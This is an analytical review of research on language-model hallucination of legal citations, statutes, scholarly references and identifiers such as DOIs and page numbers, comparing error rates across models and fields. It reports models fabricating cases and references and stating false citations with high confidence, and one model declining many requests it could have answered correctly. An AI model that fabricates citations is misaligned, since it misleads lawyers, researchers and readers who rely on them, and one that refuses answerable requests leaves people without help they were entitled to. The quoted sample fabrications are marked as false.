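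Two of the names in the table are real. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a Supreme Court decision at 516 U.S. 217, and *In re BDC 56* is a Second Circuit decision at 330 F.3d 111. In both, ChatGPT kept the volume number and changed the reporter, page, court and year. *Varghese* also cites six decisions with correct names and citations, but they do not contain the words it quotes or do not support the argument.

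The lawyer's prompts mattered as well. ChatGPT's first reply described the law in general terms and cited no cases. It invented cases after he typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases". Avianca's lawyers pointed out that he had cited no existing authority for his position. If no court had ruled that way, his request had no true answer, and the model could avoid fabrication only by telling him so.

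### Older models on real cases

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked models about real cases. They sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts (the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts) and ran more than 800,000 queries on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. On questions with a checkable answer, the error rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

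Those models and their rates are long out of date, but the pattern is still useful because some of the questions have two possible answers and others have hundreds of thousands. The table shows how often GPT-4 was wrong when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
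| Did it affirm or reverse the lower court? | 45% | 50% | not asked |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |

Models seem to make more errors about which court decided a case when there are more courts to choose from. The question included the citation, and the reporter cited indicates the level of the court. Only the Supreme Court appears in the U.S. Reports, whereas 13 courts share the Federal Reporter and 94 share the Federal Supplement. The ratio of false to true answers therefore explains the zero error rate for Supreme Court cases, where only one court is possible.

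The larger number of courts explains little of the rise from 49% to 83%. A uniform guess is wrong 92.3% of the time among 13 courts and 98.9% of the time among 94, which could raise an error rate of 49% to about 53%. The other 30 points must come from knowing less about district court cases, or from guesses skewed towards famous courts, which Dahl and colleagues also observed.

All four models were close to 50% accurate, about chance, at identifying whether a court had affirmed or reversed. The weak hypothesis predicts this for a ratio of one.

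The Supreme Court questions are evidence against the strong hypothesis. Fewer than 120 people have served as justices, while the U.S. Reports have hundreds of thousands of combinations of volume and page. Yet GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 all got the author of an opinion wrong more often than its citation. The models probably saw the citations more often in training, because later opinions repeat a case's citation whenever they rely on it but usually leave out who wrote it.

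GPT-4 made fewer citation errors on cases from lower courts, whereas exposure predicts more. The other three models did worse on those cases. Refusals may account for GPT-4's result, because Dahl and colleagues count a refusal as no hallucination. They describe refusals as generally rare, but the results on quotations are hard to explain without them. When GPT-3.5 had to quote from a district court opinion, its error rate was 0% without worked examples and 100% with them. It is very unlikely to have recalled thousands of obscure opinions accurately in one condition and none in the other. It probably declined to answer without the examples and answered with them, though its knowledge and the number of possible false quotations were the same in both conditions.

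Comparing cases within the Supreme Court better isolates the effect of exposure, since the number of possible answers stays the same. Dahl and colleagues ranked cases by PageRank, which scores a case by how many others cite it, giving more weight to citations from much-cited cases. Errors fell as prominence rose, and for three of the models they fell sharply above the 90th percentile. The models also did best on decisions from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest.

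Among the courts of appeals, the models erred least on cases from some of the best-known circuits, including the Second and the Ninth. The D.C. Circuit is an exception, since lawyers consider it highly influential but the models did worst on it. A court's reputation among lawyers is only a rough proxy for how often its cases appear in training text.

### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on case law. Neither repeated the test on randomly chosen cases that produced the 58% figure, so their results don't directly update it.

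Liu and colleagues had eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT each write documents from the same 92 legal prompts. They checked more than 8,000 case citations and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the rest of the citation. The hallucination rate fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

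A model that drafts a document can stick to cases it knows, which partly explains why these rates are so much lower than Dahl's. But citing famous cases does not explain the improvement over time. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case it cited had over 500 citations, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o. The newer model cited less familiar cases and still fabricated less, presumably because it had learned more of them. The fabrication rate varied twentyfold even though the number of possible false citations stayed the same.

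In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested models available in October 2026 on CaseHOLD. In each question, the model reads a passage from a court opinion that cites a case, then chooses which of five statements describes what the cited case held. When Demir removed the passage and left only the citation, the strongest models still chose correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They had evidently linked many citations to the content of the cases.

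In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir then replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case and added "none of these" as a sixth option. Six text-generating models still often picked one of the five wrong statements, from 38% of those items for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024.

Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. They picked a wrong statement in 30% to 61% of the items. All ten models faced five wrong options and one right one, so the differences among them reflect how readily each model answers. Jev, the decision model with the fewest wrong picks, was also cautious when the correct statement was present, choosing "none" for 26% of those items. Demir tested mostly cheap models and ran the text-generating ones with little reasoning, so the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

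### Precedents and statutes in the Japanese bar exam

Legal essays cite both precedents and statutes, so the two can be compared within the same answers. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) gave GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams. Each model answered every question under three conditions, for 189 answers in total. One law school graduate then checked every mention of a law or precedent.

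The annotator marked 295 of 441 mentions of precedents (66.9%) and 381 of 2,575 mentions of laws (14.8%) as hallucinated. Of these 676 hallucinated mentions, o3 produced 539 and GPT-4o produced 45, partly because o3 cited laws and precedents more than four times as often.

One of the three conditions put the text of the relevant statutes in the prompt, which could have lowered the hallucination rate for laws. Choi and colleagues do not report laws and precedents separately by condition, but their totals limit how much this can matter. The gap in the other two conditions would be smallest if the models given the statutes had cited every law correctly and invented every precedent. Even then, in the other two conditions, the models would have hallucinated 381 of 1,662 mentions of laws (23%) and 134 of 280 mentions of precedents (48%), about twice the rate for laws.

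If models guess uniformly, the ratio of false to true answers can explain almost none of this 52-point gap, because a random choice among just 1,000 articles of a code is already wrong 99.9% of the time.

A related quantity, the share of well-formed items that exist, probably matters more. When an answer gave only a name or number, the annotator marked it as hallucinated if it was inconsistent with actual laws or precedents. Read literally, this rule accepts any article number within a code's range, even if another article governs the question, while an invented case reference would almost always fail. The 14.8% may therefore leave out some citations of real but irrelevant articles. The law professors who graded the essays noticed such problems. In the condition that supplied sample answers but no statutes, they commented on 32 answers and complained of missing or incorrect statutes in 11.

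Exposure is the other likely cause. Japan has a civil-law system, and *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) explains that in such systems codes are the primary source of law and precedent carries less weight. Textbooks, judgments and model exam answers cite the same articles repeatedly, so a model has probably seen a typical article far more often than a typical precedent. The essays are consistent with this, as they mention laws almost six times as often as precedents. But Choi and colleagues did not measure exposure, and their data cannot separate it from the effect of the annotation rule.

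### Two data-protection laws

Comparing one statute with another avoids most of these complications. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B which article of a law governs a given subject. Half the questions concerned the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has 99 articles and is widely discussed online. The other half concerned Saudi Arabia's more recent Personal Data Protection Law, which has 43 articles. The prompt allowed the models to reply that they were unsure or that no such article existed.

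A uniform guess is wrong 99.0% of the time for the European law and 97.7% for the Saudi one, so the ratio of falsehoods to truths predicts slightly more fabrication on the European law. The models fabricated 0% to 6% of their answers about the European law and 60% to 77% of those about the Saudi law. The Saudi law is less famous, and it had at least ten times as much fabrication despite having fewer than half as many alternatives. Asking in Arabic or in English made no consistent difference.

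Alrajeh did not measure how often either law appears in training text. Usage limits also cut the experiment from 720 planned answers to 372, only 55 of them from Gemini. These limitations make the exact percentages uncertain, but they are unlikely to have produced a gap this large in all three models.

The wrong answers also show partial knowledge. When a Saudi article did answer the question, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of it, and the most common error was being off by one. The models also repeated a few wrong citations, giving Article 13 twelve times and Article 7 ten times. They were therefore effectively choosing among far fewer than the full 42 articles, yet most answers were still wrong. The models' stated confidence averaged 0.91 for fabricated citations, so it gave little warning of errors.

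Some of Alrajeh's questions had no correct article, such as one asking which article of the Saudi law sets a 72-hour deadline that appears only in separate regulations. The models declined to name an article in 89% of such cases for the European law and 50% for the Saudi law. Greater exposure to a law seems to have helped the models recognise when no article applied, as well as learn its articles.

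## Scholarly references that models write on request

When a user asks a chatbot for papers on a subject, many of the references it returns may not exist. Some of these fabricated references end up in research papers and preprints. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) conservatively estimates that 146,932 did in 2025.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives no reason to expect models to invent references. Yet when researchers ask for references directly, models invent from about 10% to 98% of them, depending on the model. Plausible references vastly outnumber real ones in every field, so a guess is almost always wrong, but this doesn't explain why the range is so wide. Exposure to the references in training, model size, and how readily a model declines to answer explain more of the variation.

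### One reference, part by part

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, gives an example from GPT-4.1, which was asked for recent papers on RFM analysis, a method of sorting customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The table compares the parts of the resulting reference with the real publications they resemble.

| Part | What GPT-4.1 wrote | Closest real counterpart |
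|---|---|---|
| First two authors | P. Chitturi, B. Raghunathan | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, co-authors of a 2007 paper on product preferences |
| Other authors | R. Sciandra, J. Sikora | None identified |
| Title | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | "RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis" (Fader, Hardie and Lee, 2005) |
| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | The same journal, which exists |
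| Year, volume and pages | 2010, 12(1), 1–10 | No such article, though volume 9 did appear in 2008 |

Both titles fit the pattern "RFM and CLV: Using … for …", where CLV stands for customer lifetime value. If fifty phrases could fill each gap, this pattern alone yields 2,500 believable titles, and very few of them can belong to real papers.

The other parts of a reference multiply the count. Take a field with 10,000 papers, 100 journals and 30 years of publications. Pairing any title with any author list, journal and year gives 300 billion references, or 30 million for every real one, without any invented titles or names. Even if a specialist could reject 99.9% of them, perhaps because the author never worked on the subject, 30,000 would remain for each real paper.

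How much of this variety matters depends on both the request and the check. If a checker compares only titles, the relevant ratio is plausible titles per real title, which is much smaller than 30 million but still large.

### What researchers asked for and how they checked

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a subfield of computer science and a representative paper, and required exactly 10, 20 or 30 related references in a structured data format. They prohibited empty lists, explanations and apologies. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for at least eight papers on each of 101 topics, and told them to cite only papers they were confident exist.

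Two other audits started from existing texts. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o the abstracts of 10,000 published papers and asked for as many references as each paper had. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it.

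| Audit | Models | Items checked | What counted as real | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 13 | 331,809 references | Title more than 90% similar to a real one | 14.23% to 94.93% |
| Naser | 10 | 69,557 references | Score of 80 out of 100 for title, authors and year | 11.4% to 56.8% |
| Algaba and colleagues | 1 | 274,497 references | Approximate match in one large database | 57% |
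| Topaz and colleagues | 26 | 24,518 responses | Title at least 90% similar, then manual review | 10.2% to 98.4% |

Earlier audits covered fewer models. Walters and Wilder (2023) found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Chelli and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT with Google's Bard on references for systematic reviews.

A reference that fails a check may still be real. Naser found that 58.3% of the failures scored between 65 and 79, just below the cutoff. A second model with web access looked up 75 references in that band and judged 71 of them genuine. If all the references in the band are counted as real, the overall failure rate falls from 41.7% to 17.4%, and the rates for individual models range from 9.3% to 23.8%, a narrower spread than before. Xu and colleagues' figures are more reliable because the team checked 400 rejected references by hand and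 upheld 392 of the rejections.

In Naser's results, references failed 74.1% of the time when the prompt asked for recent advances and 55.0% when it asked for the most influential papers, yet the overall rate was only 41.7%. This may be because some prompts supplied a list of candidate papers and asked the model to pick five. If the overall rate includes those picks, it understates how often models invent references from memory.

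In Naser's control condition, the prompts told the models not to cite anything, and the 3,030 responses contained no references. Naser also concludes from this that models invent references only when someone asks for them, but the result shows only that the models followed the instruction. It doesn't show whether they would invent references without it.

The models in these audits worked without web search, except in part of Xu and colleagues' test, which switched on search and step-by-step reasoning together. The average failure rate was 54.8% with the two features and 52.7% without them. Xu and colleagues controlled both features through a third-party service, so this result is weak evidence about the search tools built into chatbots.

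### Can the ratio explain differences between fields?

In Naser's audit, 26.6% of references in natural language processing (NLP) and AI failed the check. The rate was 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science and 50.1% in structural engineering. Xu and colleagues found a wider spread within computer science, from 28.8% for computation and language to 80.2% for digital libraries.

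The ratio alone could produce these gaps only if it were implausibly low in some fields. Suppose models lacked the same share of the literature in every field and answered equally often. Even if every guess in structural engineering were wrong, guesses in NLP and AI would have to be wrong only 53% of the time to give a rate of 26.6%. That would mean about 1.1 plausible false titles for each real one. The same calculation for Xu and colleagues' two extremes gives 0.56, which would mean that real titles in computation and language outnumber plausible false ones.

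A crowded literature does make lucky hits more likely, because a formulaic title has a better chance of matching a real paper. In Naser's data, 16.5% of the titles that only one of the ten models produced matched a real publication, and some of those matches must be obscure papers that the model had learned rather than lucky guesses. Even if one guess in six hit a real title in NLP and AI, and none did in structural engineering, a rate of 50.1% would fall only to about 42%, which is still far above 26.6%.

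The invented references also vary widely, whereas the models' answers about the Saudi data-protection law kept repeating a handful of articles. When Xu and colleagues repeated the same requests, distinct titles made up 96% of GPT-5's invented references, compared with 49% of its real ones. Of the 69 passages in Topaz and colleagues' audit, 50 had contained an invented reference when they were published. Given the same passages, the models rarely reproduced those inventions and usually wrote different ones. In both computing and medicine, then, a guessed reference is already almost certain to be wrong.

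In hardware architecture, 8.6% of DeepSeek's references were invalid, compared with 99.2% of Grok 4's. The ratio of plausible falsehoods to truths can't explain this difference, because both models were writing references in the same subfield. These results are compatible with the weak hypothesis but count against the strong one.

Naser attributes the differences between fields to exposure. NLP and AI researchers publish in open preprints, conference proceedings and blogs, while structural engineers mostly use subscription journals with fewer readers. The references that passed the check support this account. Between 77% and 92% of them were open access, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 55% of the literature as a whole. Their median citation count ranged from 359 to 1,133, while typical papers in these fields have 50 to 100.

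A similar contrast appears within a single discipline. In a 2025 study that Naser summarises, Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for references on mental health. The model invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder and 28% to 29% of those on less familiar conditions, such as body dysmorphic disorder. Nothing suggests that there are several times as many plausible titles about body dysmorphic disorder as about depression.

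Online visibility is only part of the explanation. Algaba and colleagues found that GPT-4o's references were more often real in the humanities and social sciences than in the exact sciences. They attribute this partly to age, because the humanities and social sciences cite older works and GPT-4o's older references were more often real. Xu and colleagues' rates for each subfield also depend on which representative paper the prompt named. For artificial intelligence, all of Grok 4's references were invalid, and most combined pieces of the example papers it had received.

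### Famous papers and the theorists' remark

If exposure matters, a model should reproduce famous papers more accurately than obscure ones. Niimi tested this by having GPT-4.1 name five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics, then looking up all 100 in Google Scholar. Fifteen references were completely correct, 68 named a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

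For the real papers, Niimi measured how similar each generated record was to the true one, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. Beyond about 1,000 citations, GPT-4.1 reproduced many records almost verbatim. The paper that introduced the Vision Transformer, an image-recognition model, had more than 75,000 citations, and GPT-4.1 named all twelve of its authors.

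The evidence that this level is a sharp threshold for memorisation is weak. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025), an extended version of the study, places the threshold at 1,248 citations, which is the citation count of the least-cited paper in the near-perfect group. The trend line fitted to all the real papers predicts a similarity of only about 0.76 at that point, and even a record that scored 0.80 contained invented co-authors and page numbers. GPT-4.1 also made mistakes on papers with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations.

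One of Niimi's comparisons exaggerates the effect of citations. On a scale from 0 for an invented paper to 2 for a fully correct one, the average score was 1.245 above the median citation count and 0.725 below it. But all 17 invented papers presumably fell into the lower half, since they have no citations. Leaving them out raises the lower average to 1.09 and removes about two-thirds of the gap. The correlation of 0.75 avoids this problem because it includes only real papers, so it measures how well GPT-4.1 recalls a paper's details, not how often it invents a paper.

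Other audits link exposure to fabrication. About 90% of the real references that Algaba and colleagues obtained from GPT-4o were among the top 10% most cited for their field and year, and more than 60% were in the top 1%. GPT-4o's reliable knowledge therefore seems to cover a small, widely cited part of the literature.

The audits support the exception Kalai and Vempala made for very recent publications. All ten models Naser tested failed more often on recent advances than on influential papers. In Xu and colleagues' test, the share of invalid references rose from 27.6% among those dated 2000 to 98.8% among those dated 2025. The models wrote these dates themselves, and many had little training data from 2025.

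Recency cannot explain the 27.6%, though. Papers from 2000 were more than two decades old when developers trained these models, so few should be singletons. Under the singleton rate, a paper that appears twice counts as one the model could know, but GPT-4.1 seems to need far more repetition. On Niimi's fitted curve, similarity is halfway through its range at about 90 citations. Something other than absence from the corpus must limit what models retain.

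### Larger models remember more papers

If limited capacity is that other cause, as Kalai and Vempala suggested, larger models should invent fewer references than smaller ones. The audits mostly show this pattern. Topaz and colleagues found that when they tested models of different sizes from the same developer, the smallest always produced the lowest share of verifiable references, meaning real papers with an identifier that led to them. The share was 2.2% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 36.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, it rose from 0.9% at 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) to 12.9% at 235 billion. In Naser's audit, Maverick's failure rate was 33.5% and Scout's was 49.4%.

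Neither audit isolates the effect of size, because models in the same family can also differ in their training data and post-training. Newer models don't always do better. Naser found that the failure rate rose from 48.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Still, Topaz and colleagues found a relation with size within families that was consistent enough to make limited capacity a credible part of the explanation.

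Capacity also helps explain errors about papers that a model must have encountered thousands of times. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks in a 2014 paper, "Generative adversarial nets", and published "Generative adversarial networks" in a different venue in 2020. GPT-4.1 credited them with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which is neither paper's title and resembles the titles of surveys on the subject. Niimi suggests that similar records interfere with one another in the model's memory.

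Interference of this kind could let the ratio affect fabrication indirectly, through memory, as the theory allows. NLP and AI has thousands of similarly titled papers, yet it had the lowest fabrication rate of Naser's four fields. If interference were the main influence, crowded fields should have the highest rates, so any such effect must be weaker than the benefit of exposure.

### Requests that leave no room for "I don't know"

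Several of these experiments made answering almost compulsory. Niimi's prompt required structured data with no additional explanation. It allowed GPT-4.1 to leave uncertain fields blank, but the format ruled out a reply of "I don't know". Xu and colleagues insisted on the full number of references. The fabrication rates in these experiments therefore describe what models produce under pressure to answer, and a user who tells the model that a shorter list is fine might get fewer invented references.

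Asking for a longer list has little effect on the share of references that are invented. Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30 references. In Algaba and colleagues' data, the correlation between the number requested and the share that existed was only −0.10. Models therefore seem to mix real and invented references from the start. If they listed the papers they knew first and invented the rest, the invented share would probably be much larger in longer lists.

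Removing the pressure to answer often doesn't make models decline. Topaz and colleagues counted refusals separately, yet 24 of the 26 models they tested declined fewer than 3% of requests. The other two were Claude Haiku 4.5, which declined 14.9%, and Claude Opus 4.8, which declined 52.1%. As a result, Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in the audit, at 10.2% of all responses.

However, Opus 4.8's refusals were not well targeted. When it answered, 21.3% of its references were invented. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 declined hardly any requests, and the published figures imply that between 13.0% and 22.4% of its responses were invented. If Opus 4.8 had mainly declined when it lacked a suitable paper, its remaining answers should have been much more reliable than those of Opus 4.6. The two models may differ in which papers they can recall, but this comparison suggests that Opus 4.8 also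 declined many requests it could have answered correctly.

Some newer models instead give more references without being asked. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared 2025 models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families with their 2026 successors, all without internet access. The newer models cited far more works. The number of invented references per response rose in all four pairs, and several-fold in three, even where the share of false references did not rise.

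The paper's tentative explanation is that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing the sources they retrieve. Without those tools, the models may still write references and invent the details that a search would have supplied. If so, training that makes citations more reliable with search also makes models more likely to fabricate them without it. Testing this would require comparing versions of the same model trained with and without search.

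## Identifiers: page numbers, DOIs, codes and package names

A model with web search can find the right paper and still get its details wrong. Models most often make mistakes in a reference's identifiers, such as page numbers, issue numbers and DOIs (the permanent codes that publishers register for articles).

Identifiers are useful for testing how the false-to-true ratio affects fabrication because their possible values are easy to count. One reference contains several identifiers, some with a few dozen possible values and some with trillions, so the ratio can vary while the paper stays the same. Package names, which programmers use to install shared code, also allow a comparison between a registry with under a million names and one with several million.

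### How full each system is

PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical research, holds about 40 million records. They use about 40% of the possible numbers of up to eight digits, the same share as in the imaginary catalogue described earlier. But PubMed numbers its records in sequence, so almost every number below the newest one belongs to a real record. If a model has learned roughly how high the numbers go, the ones it makes up will mostly be mismatched, meaning that they belong to other papers.

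A DOI has a prefix that identifies the publisher and a suffix that the publisher chooses. Recent suffixes from the Association for Computing Machinery consist of two seven-digit numbers, which allow 100 trillion combinations. Even a billion DOIs, more than all publishers have registered so far, would use only 0.001% of these combinations, so a made-up DOI of this kind almost always leads nowhere. The American Physical Society builds its suffixes from the journal, volume and article number. That leaves fewer gaps, so a guess in that style is more likely to reach a real article.

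Book numbers (ISBNs) and chemical registry numbers end in a check digit calculated from the other digits. Anyone who repeats the calculation can reject nine out of ten random strings without looking anything up, so those strings do not count as plausible alternatives.

Package names have no fixed length, so the possible names are harder to count. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports about 4.2 million names in npm, the JavaScript package registry, and about 857,000 in PyPI, the Python one. Combining any three words from a list of 2,000 computing terms gives eight billion possible names. Even if every registered name had that form, registered names would make up a very small share of the total.

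| Identifier | Well-formed values | Share in use | Where a random one leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page in a journal volume | Hundreds or thousands | Nearly all | A different article |
| PubMed number of up to eight digits | 100 million | About 40% | A different article or nothing |
| npm name of three common words | 8 billion | At most 0.05% | Almost always nothing |
| PyPI name of three common words | 8 billion | At most 0.01% | Almost always nothing |
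| DOI with a 14-digit suffix | 100 trillion | Under 0.001% | Nothing |

As with the imaginary catalogue, these shares affect only the kind of error, not how often a guess is right.

### One paper, nine fields

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author for each of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They asked for each reference in BibTeX, a format that stores each part of a reference in a labelled field. All three models could search the web. They compared nine fields in each entry with records from publishers and library databases, and accepted details from any version of the paper they had on record, such as a preprint.

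The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. They left out 10.1% of the fields. Another 3.5% were partially correct, 1.8% were fabrications with no traceable source, and 1.0% were substitutions from a different paper or the wrong version. Omissions were more than three times as common as fabrications and substitutions combined.

The table gives the accuracy of eight fields and roughly how many values each could take. The ninth field, the type of publication, was correct 91.1% of the time. "Popular" papers are among the most cited from 2010 to 2022, and "recent" ones date from 2025 and 2026.

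| Field | Possible values | All papers | Popular | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Given in the prompt | 91.1% | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Year | 17 | 88.3% | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| Journal or conference | Hundreds | 87.6% | 97.4% | 67.0% |
| Volume | Hundreds | 83.3% | 89.8% | 57.2% |
| Title | Given in the prompt | 80.6% | 90.6% | 71.6% |
| Pages | Thousands | 77.5% | 93.2% | 41.4% |
| DOI | Trillions | 75.5% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
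| Issue number | Usually under 60 | 72.0% | 74.1% | 59.3% |

Accuracy on authors and titles reveals little about the effect of the ratio of plausible falsehoods to truths, because the prompt supplied both fields. Rao and Callison-Burch also counted the author field as correct if the first author's surname matched. When they required every author's surname to match, accuracy fell to 79.6%. Most title errors were partial matches, often with small differences in formatting.

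Among the other fields, accuracy falls roughly as the number of possible values rises. Page numbers and DOIs have many possible values and low accuracy, as the hypothesis predicts. The issue number is an exception, since it has few possible values but the lowest accuracy of all.

If the models guessed blindly whenever they didn't know an answer, the ratio of plausible falsehoods to truths could not produce differences this large. A blind guess among 17 years is already wrong 94% of the time. The models failed to give the correct year in 11.7% of cases, and going from 17 options to trillions could raise that only to about 12.4%. They failed to give the correct DOI in 24.5% of cases.

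But a model rarely guesses a year blindly, because a paper's subject suggests roughly when it appeared. If the model has narrowed the year to two equally likely candidates, its guess is wrong half the time. For a citation detail that the model had to guess just as often, but from countless alternatives, the error rate would be twice as high, at 23.4%. In that case, the effective number of alternatives could explain nearly the whole difference between years and DOIs.

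This explanation does not work for popular papers, where the models failed on 1.3% of years and 6.8% of page numbers. That is a fivefold difference, and choosing evenly between two years could explain only a twofold one. The models must have recalled or found the years of these papers more often than the page numbers.

Comparing pages with DOIs also counts against the strong hypothesis. A DOI has about a billion times as many possible values as a page range, yet the models' overall accuracy was only two percentage points lower on DOIs. For recent papers, they did better on DOIs than on pages.

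### Blank issue numbers

The models failed to give the correct issue number in 28.0% of cases. They left it blank in 24.9% and gave a wrong number in only about 3.1%. For DOIs, they left 16.0% blank and got about 8.5% wrong. The low accuracy for issue numbers comes mostly from omission rather than fabrication, so it doesn't contradict the hypothesis.

The models may have learned to leave these blanks from published bibliographies, many of which omit issue numbers. For popular papers, the models gave the right pages 93.2% of the time but the right issue number only 74.1% of the time. A source that lists the pages will often list the issue too, so the blanks do not look like caution about unknown facts.

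The three models also differed in how they failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left out the most fields, 13.8%, while GPT-5 had the highest fabrication rate, 2.2%. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 80.4% and 81.4%, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model tends to omit details or fabricate them.

Counting only wrong values, DOIs had a higher error rate than issue numbers, 8.5% against 3.1%, as the hypothesis predicts. Part of this gap comes from the grading. Another language model judged the values that did not match any record, and a person rechecked a sample that included 76 DOIs. Of these, 29 belonged to another version of the same paper, such as its preprint. If that share applied to all the wrong DOIs, only about 5% of DOIs would be wrong in a more serious way. The remaining difference is small, given that a DOI has roughly a trillion times as many alternatives as an issue number.

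### The same fields in recent papers

Across all nine fields, accuracy fell from 92.7% for popular papers to 82.0% for papers with few citations and 65.0% for recent ones. The number of possible years, pages and DOIs was about the same for all three groups, so the ratio of plausible falsehoods to truths cannot explain the 27.7-point drop.

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude from indirect evidence that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. Popular papers are also easier to find, because more websites list their details. The models searched for 97.4% of the entries, but the companies' search tools don't show whether a model copied a field from a page or wrote it from memory.

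GPT-5's results on AI papers suggest that search matters as well. Its accuracy was 59.7% for papers from 2025 and 34.6% for papers from 2026. Its training data is most reliable up to October 2024, so it is unlikely to have memorised either group. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy on 2026 papers to search engines having indexed fewer of them. For a model with search, exposure therefore includes both how often a fact appeared in training and how easily the model can find it now.

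Search quality also varied between models. Gemini 3 Flash scored 9.7 points lower on recent papers than on popular ones, while GPT-5 dropped 34.8 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped 38.7. GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources per entry and Gemini consulted 8, so reading more did not guarantee better results.

The ratio may still influence which fields lose the most accuracy when a model lacks the facts. Accuracy on page numbers was 51.8 points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, while accuracy on the year was 31.7 points lower. We would expect this if models can narrow down a year but not a page range. However, publishers often put an article online before they assign its pages, so search results for a new paper may lack them. DOI accuracy fell by only 37.8 points, even though DOIs have far more alternatives than pages, perhaps because a DOI is usually available as soon as the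 article is.

### What a database lookup repaired

To correct such errors, Rao and Callison-Burch built clibib, a small program that fetches references through a server run by the makers of Zotero, a reference manager. The server draws on publishers' records and library databases, and no language model writes the references.

In one design, GPT-5 and Claude could call the lookup tool clibib while they searched. This raised their combined accuracy from 80.9% to 85.3%, but they also introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields they had previously got right. The tool corrected 49.2% of the missing fields but only 18.1% of the fabricated ones. A fabrication often meant that the model had identified the wrong paper, which it then looked up.

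In a second design, each of the three models first wrote an entry and then revised it against the record that clibib returned. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, and the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The models introduced errors into only 0.8% of the correct fields. Issue numbers improved most, by 22.1 points, which confirms that many of the blanks had a recorded value.

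The two researchers credit the better result to separating the search from the revision. But the second design also started the lookup from the address, DOI or title in the researchers' own data, whereas in the first the model had to find the paper's DOI or web address before using the tool. The second design may therefore do less well in ordinary use, when a user knows only a title and an author.

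Because clibib also supplied much of the answer key, the gains could be partly circular. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this by excluding materials science, the one subject for which they had no independent database. The gain on the remaining papers was 9.8 points, slightly larger than the overall gain, so circularity probably did not inflate the overall figure.

### Which fields GPT-4.1 memorised

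The comparison between fields has one serious weakness as a natural experiment, because the same paper's details do not all appear equally often. A blog post may mention a title and an author, while page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists and library records. Page numbers have more alternatives than years or venues, but they also appear less often than titles, so the comparison does not separate the two effects.

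Niimi studied references that GPT-4.1 generated without web search, checking seven fields in each of the 68 that named a real paper but contained errors. The more citations a paper had, the more fields were correct. Titles and first authors improved steadily, but co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volumes and pages remained unreliable even for famous papers.

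| Field | Correlation between being correct and the logarithm of citations |
|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 |
| Co-authors | 0.57 |
| First author | 0.50 |
| Journal | 0.37 |
| Pages | 0.31 |
| Volume | 0.25 |
| Year | 0.04 |

Niimi attributes this order to exposure. Titles have at least as many plausible alternatives as page numbers, yet GPT-4.1 learned them first, so the number of alternatives cannot determine the order. The correlations probably understate the effect of citations, because Niimi left out the 15 entirely correct references, which included some of the most cited papers.

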